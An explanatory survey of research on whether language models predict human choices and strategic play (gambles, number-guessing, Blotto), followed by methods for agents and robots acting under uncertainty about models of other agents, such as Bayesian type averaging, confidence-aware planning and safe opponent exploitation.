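All five models date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Some newer models also follow expected value closely when they gamble for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and 3% of the time when it was lower. The figures were 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 83% and 54% for the older GPT-4o mini. These results don't show how the models expect people to choose, because a model could maximise expected value itself while expecting people to choose differently.

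Telling a language model to think like a person may not make it choose like one. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The game's expected value is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest amount to play. Asking the models to reason as human decision-makers removed some extreme answers but left most of their underlying response patterns unchanged.

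### Inferring what someone likes

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what a person wants from their choice. They adapted an earlier psychology experiment in which participants saw 47 choices between bags of sweets. Each chosen bag contained a particular sweet, X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X.

A rational observer can do this by combining the Boltzmann formula with Bayes' rule. Suppose X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the chooser, every other sweet is worth 1, and β is 1. The probability that X is worth 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.64 if she gives up one other sweet for it, and to 0.73 if she gives up two, because the larger sacrifice is stronger evidence that she values X. The full model did the same without assuming fixed values for the other sweets.

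People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of this kind of model. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated at 0.95 with the model's and 0.97 with people's. In a second version, electric shocks replaced the sweets. People's rankings matched the rational model's less closely (0.90), and GPT-4o's were closer to people's (0.87) than to the model's (0.68). GPT-4o may therefore share some human shortcuts as well as people's assumption that others are rational.

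Liu and colleagues concluded that language models match people's expectations of each other's behaviour more closely than they match people's actual behaviour. If so, asking people whether a model seems human is a poor test of whether it can predict what people do, because a model that expects too much rationality will seem right to a person who makes the same mistake. The researchers also pointed out that developers have to choose whether a model should match people's expectations or their behaviour. A model that stands in for customers in market research needs to make customers' mistakes, but an assistant may be more useful if it doesn't.

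The two experiments don't fully establish this contrast, because nobody asked people to predict the gambles. Liu and colleagues cited earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were, which supports their conclusion but comes from a different experiment. Choosing sweets is also easy, so assuming that the chooser is rational may be quite accurate. Temptation and ignorance couldn't affect the choice in that task, but people consider both when they see Alice go into the doughnut shop.

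### Guessing numbers against people

In the number-guessing game, a player who expects too much reasoning from the others will guess too low. Alekseenko and colleagues replicated 16 versions of the game that other researchers had run with people. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. They described the opponents to each model and asked for its guess 50 times per version.

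The table shows three versions, each with 18 players and a target of two-thirds of the mean. The "best guess" is the number that would equal the target if the other 17 players averaged the same as the people in the original experiment.

| Opponents | People's average | Best guess | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students from various faculties | 36.7 | 24 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
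| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Audiences at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 0.7 |

The models mostly guessed lower than people did. HSE University's news article about the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, reported that models often lose because they play "too smart". But people guess too high in this game, so a player can guess lower than people do without overestimating them.

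The models erred in both directions relative to the best guess. All five guessed too low against the mixed group of students, although the two GPT models were only about 2 away. Four guessed too high against the economics students, and three did against the conference audiences. Only Llama guessed too low every time.

The guesses are harder to interpret because the instructions described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. This could have led a model to guess what a student would guess instead of making the guess most likely to win.

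The models adjusted to their opponents. GPT-4o averaged 30.4 against people who scored low on a test of whether they check their intuitive answers, and 8.6 against people who scored high. All five models moved in the expected direction in all six comparisons where earlier experiments or theory gave a reason to expect a difference.

The models did worse at noticing when they didn't need to predict anyone's choice. With only two players and a target of two-thirds of the mean, the lower number always wins. If one player chooses 0 and the other 30, the mean is 15 and the target is 10, so 0 is closer. Choosing 0 is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that no other choice does better, whatever the opponent does. None of the models explained this, not even Llama, which averaged 0.9 against one conference-goer and so must usually have chosen 0 or something close to it. People also find this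 hard. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of conference-goers chose 0.

Alekseenko and colleagues noted that models don't always look more sophisticated than people. Other researchers found that models looked less sophisticated than people in the 11–20 game. *BehaviorBench* (2026) includes a more direct test of the guessing game, in which a model plays against the recorded choices of real people. This shows whether the model's guess would have won, not just whether it resembles people's guesses.

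### A belief about people or a textbook answer?

A model might guess 0 because it expects everyone else to reason perfectly, or because game theory textbooks give 0 as the answer. Teo (2026) argues for the second explanation in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. On this account, people depart from the textbook solution because they can't do all the reasoning it requires. A language model trained on text containing the solution can repeat it without doing that reasoning, so its low guess is weak evidence of what it expects from others.

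Teo suggests four ways to test this, including rewording the game and checking whether play changes over repeated rounds as it does with people. But the paper reports no new experiments. Its theory is also hard to refute as it stands, because the "textbook solution" can be an equilibrium or a level-k prediction, depending on the game, so many different guesses could count as recited.

Alekseenko and colleagues' results are mixed evidence on whether the models were predicting people or recalling memorised answers. When the researchers turned the game into a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, most of the models played much as before. This suggests that they weren't relying on the familiar wording, though they could still have recognised the puzzle. The models' adjustments to different opponents are better evidence that they were predicting people, because a single memorised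 answer would have been the same for everyone. But the models' training data could also have included the finding that experts choose lower numbers than students.

The answer may differ between models. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations by type. Llama cited the equilibrium or unlimited steps of reasoning in 487 of its 800 answers, while Claude did so in only 16 and usually stopped after a few steps. If these explanations reflect how the models chose their guesses, it is more plausible that Llama was reciting the textbook answer than that Claude was.

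In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked for signs of recitation in a game with repeated rounds. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and can put any number into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round.

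Teo ran this game with versions of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. On average, their contributions rose slightly at every size. The largest version gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known number of rounds, as theory predicts. But it didn't cut its contribution in the last round, when a selfish player has nothing left to gain by cooperating. Teo concluded that the models retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the general type of game and stick to it, without working out what each round requires.

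This is suggestive, but the models may have kept contributing because their training had made them cooperative. Versions trained to follow instructions contributed more from the start than versions without this training. When told the other players' average contribution, the largest version adjusted its own about as much as people do, so it could respond to other players. Teo also noted that stronger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round.

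### A game without a textbook answer

In a *Colonel Blotto* game, players divide limited resources among several contests, and no single division is best against every opponent. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

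The obvious plan is to spread the trips evenly, with 11 in each state and one left over. An opponent can beat this by making 12 trips to each of eight states and only 4 to the ninth. Someone who expects that plan can give up another state to strengthen the rest, and so on. In the tournaments, the most successful players usually concentrated on five states but still sent a few trips to the other four, in case an opponent had neglected them.

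In the largest tournament, 207 plans from people and 207 from 26 language models all played each other. People took all top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. About 27% of the models' plans were in the least sophisticated category, which includes the even split, compared with 7% of people's. The models also favoured certain numbers, and 43% of the numbers in their plans ended in 1.

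But the best models did better than the average person. Each match was worth one point in total, so the published scores imply that people averaged about 238 points out of a possible 413. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 averaged 291, GPT-5 averaged 277 and OpenAI's o3 averaged 268. Much weaker models, some scoring below 100, pulled down the overall average for language models.

A model that splits evenly hardly takes other people into account, so it isn't overestimating how rational they are. The contrast with the guessing game fits Teo's view that models look sophisticated when they can retrieve a known solution. It could also just mean that Blotto is harder, since a player has to choose nine numbers and can't improve simply by guessing lower.

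### How people play against language models

People also have to decide how rational to expect a language model to be. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. They chose an average of 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%.

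Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize, although the game gives players no reason to cooperate.

Both groups were wrong about the models the researchers had used, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which had each chosen 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' chances, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. Against better-informed opponents, it could have made them lose.

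The order of the tasks may explain some of the difference, because the students always played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people was the very first task. Without that session, the difference in averages fell from about 6 to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

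In the Blotto tournaments, by contrast, people hardly changed their plans when language models joined. They may not have known which way to adjust. Anyone who expects a smarter opponent in the guessing game can choose a lower number, but Blotto has no equivalent adjustment. The tournaments also mixed models with people, so a plan designed to beat only the models could have lost to the human players.

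### Training a model on human choices

Researchers can train a language model on records of what people chose, so it doesn't have to rely on what it has read about people. Liu and colleagues noted that others had done this with the same collection of gambles, and that the resulting model predicted people's choices about as well as the best specialised methods. Language models therefore don't inevitably overestimate how rational people are.

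*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in *Nature*, extended this approach to many kinds of experiment. The researchers trained a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure or moved to a new subject area.

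Centaur learns patterns from people's choices, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether people discount the future hyperbolically or exaggerate small probabilities. The neural network that imitated drivers learned in the same way, but its training was far less varied. Like that network, Centaur could predict the smoker's next cigarette without revealing that he wishes he could quit.

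It is also harder to learn *why* people choose as they do from a large neural network than from a short formula. The *Nature* paper partly addresses this by finding choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple model got wrong, then using them to improve the simple model. The improved model predicted as well as Centaur on that task and was still easy to interpret.

Critics of using language models in place of people doubt that the models' human-like choices come from human-like reasoning. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* proposes changing the structure of a decision and checking whether a model's answers shift as people's do. Centaur's success on altered tasks is encouraging by this standard, but how encouraging depends on how large the alterations were. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo argues that training on human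 responses has narrowed the gap between models and people but not closed it in strategic games, where each player's choice depends on what they expect from the others. Teo didn't test Centaur, so training on enough human play might still close the gap.

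## How should an agent act when it does not know which model is right?

A delivery robot in a corridor has to move before it knows whether the woman walking towards it is better described by her goals or by her habits. It can average over the models it has, rely less on a model as its predictions fail, choose an action that won't turn out too badly if the model is wrong, or spend time working out a better model. It can also combine these methods, because they deal with different kinds of error.

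### Averaging over models

An agent that averages keeps a probability for each model of the other agent and chooses the action a with the highest expected value across all of them:

value of a = Σ P(m | record) Σ P(b | m) U(a, b)

Here m is a model, b is an action the other agent might take, and U(a, b) is the value of the result. Interactive POMDPs use this method, as did the earlier rock-paper-scissors calculation, which allowed for the chance that the opponent had caught on. The candidate models can include both goal models and habit models.

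Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, studied when averaging works. They call each model a *type* and treat it as a program that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. Extending a result from game theory, they proved that if the other agent has one fixed type, and the agent's list includes that type with a starting probability above zero, the agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as we like. In tests on 78 simple games, the agent often identified the true type within five rounds, yet its starting probabilities affected its payoffs long afterwards because they had changed its opening moves and the other player had responded to those moves.

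This guarantee disappears if the true type isn't on the list. Albrecht and colleagues gave the example of a player who alternates between left and right. The agent considers only two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats "left, right, right". Suppose each type makes a mistake one time in ten, so that no sequence of moves is impossible. Both types predict three of the first six moves correctly, so if they started with equal probabilities, their probabilities are still equal after six moves. Those probabilities don't show that both types predict poorly. A model that treated each move as a coin toss would have given the six moves a probability of 1/64, about 21 times what either type gave them.

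The agent can also become confident in a false model. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, but the agent considers only two models, in which he plays it 40% or 70% of the time. If he plays rock in 50 of the first 100 rounds, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 790 to 1 in favour of the 40% model, even though both models are false. The comparison of agents with devices had the same weakness. It favoured the device description of a random walk, even though both descriptions predicted the walk worse than guessing.

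An agent with a false model can still act well. Suppose its task is to choose the same side as the alternating player just once. Both of its types correctly predict that he will go right on the second move, so it succeeds. But if its only type repeats "right, left", it will choose the wrong side every time and always expect to succeed on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues suggested including a type that learns from the player's moves, for example by counting which move usually follows which.

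To detect that every type is wrong, the agent has to compare the types' predictions with what the other player did, as well as with each other. Albrecht and colleagues designed a statistical test for this. In their example, a player chooses among three actions in each of five rounds, and the type under test gave the chosen actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. None of these is zero, so the agent can't reject the type outright. One of their scores divides each probability by that of the round's most likely action and averages the results, which gives 0.47. If the type were correct, this score would average 0.81, and one as low as 0.47 would come up only about 0.3% of the time. The full method combines several scores and uses simulated actions to estimate how much they should vary. An agent that keeps rejecting its types can look for new ones or fall back on a *maximin* strategy,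 which has the best worst-case outcome.

Language models make it easier to write a long list of candidate models. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, the method ROTE uses a language model to write the candidates as programs. When ROTE has seen a household robot pick up a toy, some programs predict that the robot will tidy the bedroom and others that it will put toys on the living-room chairs. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, ROTE gives most of the weight to the second group. A longer list is less likely to omit the right program. But the weights only compare the programs with each other, so a program with a high weight may still predict badly.

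### Trusting a model less when it fails

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) kept a single kind of model and varied the robot's confidence in it. The robot was a small quadcopter crossing a room where a person was walking. It could fly at only a quarter of a metre per second, about a quarter of walking speed, so it had to get out of the way early.

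The robot used a Boltzmann model in which the person wants to reach a known place by the shortest route. Fisac and colleagues interpreted β as how well the model explains the person's behaviour, whereas researchers usually interpret it as how rational the person is. A woman who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the robot's model can't explain her detour if it doesn't include the spill.

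Suppose the assumed goal is far off, and she can step one metre towards it, to either side, or away from it. A step to the side leaves her about one metre further from the goal than a step towards it would, and a step away leaves her two metres further. The robot considers only β = 0 and β = 2, and starts with a probability of 1/2 for each. It then sees her step away from the goal.

| Next step | Chance if β = 0 | Chance if β = 2 | Robot's prediction before | Robot's prediction after |
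|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| To the left | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| To the right | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Away from the goal | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The step away had a probability of 0.25 under β = 0 and 0.014 under β = 2. Bayes' rule therefore lowers the probability of β = 2 from 0.5 to 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.25), or about 0.05, so the robot now expects that she could go almost anywhere. She would have to take three steps towards the goal before β = 2 was again the more likely value. The real system used about ten values of β and gave old observations less weight.

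The robot rejects any route on which it calculates more than a 1% chance of a collision. When it becomes less certain where the person will walk, it has to allow for her turning towards it, so it leaves more room.

To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with the quadcopter. They compared a robot that inferred β with two that kept it fixed, at 0.05 and at 10:

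- When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about, all three robots did about equally well.
- When people walked round a spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot that inferred β kept further away than the other two and also reached its destination sooner.
- When people visited two known goals and then walked back to the start, which the robot had not considered as a goal, all three kept a similar distance. The robot that inferred β was several seconds faster.

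The robot with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people near the spill, even though it was set to the lowest confidence in its model. This may be because a very spread-out prediction gives each place a low probability, so more routes stay under the 1% limit. Fisac and colleagues compared their method only with two extreme fixed values of β, so a well-chosen middle value might have done nearly as well. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the robot.

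A route that met the 1% limit could still have a higher total risk of collision, because the robot saved time by using the highest chance of a collision at any one moment as its estimate for the whole route. If a route had two separate moments with a 1% chance each, the total could be nearly 2%. Fisac and colleagues relied on constant replanning to correct such underestimates.

A fall in β can show within a step or two that a goal model has stopped working, but not why. Lowering β then reduces the error without correcting it, because the robot predicts random wandering for a woman who may be walking straight to a door it doesn't know about. Fisac and colleagues suggested tracking her possible goals together with β where this is practical. The method also can't detect a wrong goal that lies in the direction she is walking. If she is heading for a door just beyond the assumed goal, every step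 will raise the robot's confidence until she passes that goal.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work by speeding up the inference with hardware acceleration. An agent built on a language model could use the same idea by inferring ROTE's error rate ε as it watches, instead of fixing it in advance. It would then become less certain whenever its best programs started to fail.

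### Limiting the cost of a wrong model

An opponent can deliberately act so that a false model looks right. In a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, an agent can limit the damage without knowing which model is true by choosing how far to depart from the equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how far its average result against the best possible opponent falls below that guarantee.

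Suppose you think you are facing the earlier rock-paper-scissors opponent, who plays rock half the time and the other two moves equally often.

| What you play | Average gain per round if you are right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each move one-third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

Mixing paper with rock keeps two-thirds of the gain from always playing paper, with only one-third of the exploitability, because an opponent who plays scissors to beat paper will sometimes lose to rock. A cruder compromise, playing the equilibrium strategy in two-thirds of rounds and paper in the rest, is just as exploitable but gains only 0.08.

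Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the *restricted Nash response*, a way to find good compromises. We imagine a modified game in which the opponent must follow our model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. We then find an equilibrium of that game and play our strategy from it. In the example, this means playing each move equally often if p is below 2/3, paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper if p is higher. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any p above 0, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable earns more against the model.

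They tested the method on two-player Texas hold'em, using seven poker programs as targets. For each target, they built an approximate best response, designed only to win as much as possible against it, and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100. The figures in the table are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750. The averages cover all seven targets and a program that approximates equilibrium play.

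| Target | Best response against target | Best response on average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response on average | Equilibrium program against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |

The best responses won heavily against the programs they targeted but lost to most others. Even A60, a very weak player, beat all six best responses aimed at other programs. The restricted responses won less from their targets but did about as well on average as the equilibrium program, which averaged 56.

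A restricted response limits the losses from a wrong model but doesn't detect that the model is wrong. If the opponent changes his play, a program using that response can keep losing up to its limit in every hand. Johanson and colleagues therefore had a program choose among several restricted responses according to how well each was doing. It won more than the equilibrium program did against two competition programs that none of these responses had been designed for. A program that chose among best responses in the same way did poorly.

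*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the agent's expected payoff never fall below the equilibrium guarantee. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that the earlier algorithms do this by keeping a running count of *gifts*, which are opponent mistakes that give an equilibrium player more than the guarantee. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts, because an equilibrium player averages 0 whatever the opponent does. Suppose we add a useless fourth move that always loses 1 point. If your opponent plays it once, you can then risk 1 point. For example, you could play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third for three rounds, risking an average loss of 0.33 in each, and still expect to break even or better overall. Habits such as playing too much rock don't count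 as gifts, because they lose nothing against an equilibrium player.

How much an agent must risk depends on the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that in a version of this game, an agent that falls at most 0.5 short of the best possible result when its belief about its opponent is right must risk falling at least 1.5 short when that belief is wrong. But an agent that plays many rounds can learn from the results. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines learning with cautious play and proves that an agent can exploit weak strategies in repeated games with essentially no expected risk.

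*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) adds detection to restricted responses. The agent starts from equilibrium play and counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations. Suppose a perfect player would raise 30% of the time. If the agent can infer from its counts, with enough confidence, that the opponent raises between 45% and 60% of the time, it concludes that the opponent isn't playing perfectly. It then assumes the smallest departure that fits the data, 45%, and computes restricted responses to that. Before using a response, it calculates exactly how much that strategy could lose to the best possible opponent, and discards it if the loss exceeds a set limit.

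In a small poker game called Leduc hold'em, this method earned 6.2 times as much as a rule that waited for its winnings to confirm a weakness before exploiting it. Mixing equilibrium play with a full best response exceeded the safety budget by a factor of 13.6. Li and Huang's agent never exceeded it, because a wrong model can reduce the agent's gains but can't affect its worst-case calculation. The opponents were scripted, and the games were small enough for exact calculation. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had enough evidence to act. Agents may also need to try unusual moves to learn about an opponent, and *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) counts these experiments against a similar safety budget.

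The same safeguard should work if the prediction comes from a language model, since the worst case depends only on the strategy the agent plays. But nobody can calculate an exact worst case for an open-ended negotiation. Guarding against the worst case also makes less sense with a partner, who is more likely to be clumsy than hostile. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* covers games in which the players' interests may partly agree. Their agent decides how far to rely on a prediction based on its confidence in it and a chosen safety margin.

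### Deciding whether a better model is worth the cost

A more detailed model takes time to build and run, and it is useful only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose the delivery robot wants to pass a doorway before the woman reaches it. Waiting would delay the robot by 2 seconds. Going would cause no delay if she walks past, but a 10-second delay if she turns in at the door, because the robot would then have to stop and back up. A simple model gives a 30% chance that she will turn in. Going would delay the robot by 3 seconds on average, so it waits.

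If the robot could predict perfectly what she will do, it would wait 30% of the time and go 70% of the time, losing 0.6 seconds on average. Even a perfect model therefore saves at most 1.4 seconds on average. A model that is right 80% of the time, whatever she does, would lower the average loss to about 1.36 seconds, a saving of 0.64. If that model takes a second to run, the robot should wait without running it.

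When the simple model gives only a 2% chance that she will turn in, the robot goes and loses an average of 0.2 seconds, and a perfect model would save it only 0.16 seconds. If the doorway is wide enough for both of them, no prediction can change what the robot should do, so a better model would not help.

A model's value also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. In the tiger game, modelling the other player's beliefs helped only when there were more turns to come. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi noted that a model could also include the other agent's processor speed and memory, which would make it more accurate but more complicated. Those details might matter only against an opponent with limited time to think.

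Working out the exact value of a model can take longer than running it. It is quicker to check whether all the plausible models recommend the same action. If they do, the agent can act without choosing between them, like the agent whose two types both predicted that the alternating player would go right. Albrecht and colleagues also showed how designers can check in advance whether an agent with inaccurate types will complete its task as often and as quickly as one that knows the true types. The designers must know the true types to do this, so the method is most useful in simulation.

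Agents built on language models use much of their computation to generate text. According to *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, methods that use language models to infer goals often generate thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) for each prediction. ROTE does most of its computation at the start, when it writes its programs. If writing them takes 20 seconds, running them takes almost no time, and asking a language model directly takes 2 seconds per prediction, ROTE takes less total time from the eleventh prediction onwards.

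All these calculations depend on the model the agent already has. If the simple model gives a 2% chance that the woman will turn in at the door when the true chance is 30%, the robot will calculate that a better model could save it only 0.16 seconds, when a perfect one would save 2.4 seconds. The robot therefore needs another sign that the simple model is failing, such as a falling β or a failed statistical test. Fisac and colleagues suggested that a robot that can't re-estimate a person's goals continually should re-estimate them when its confidence in its model falls.
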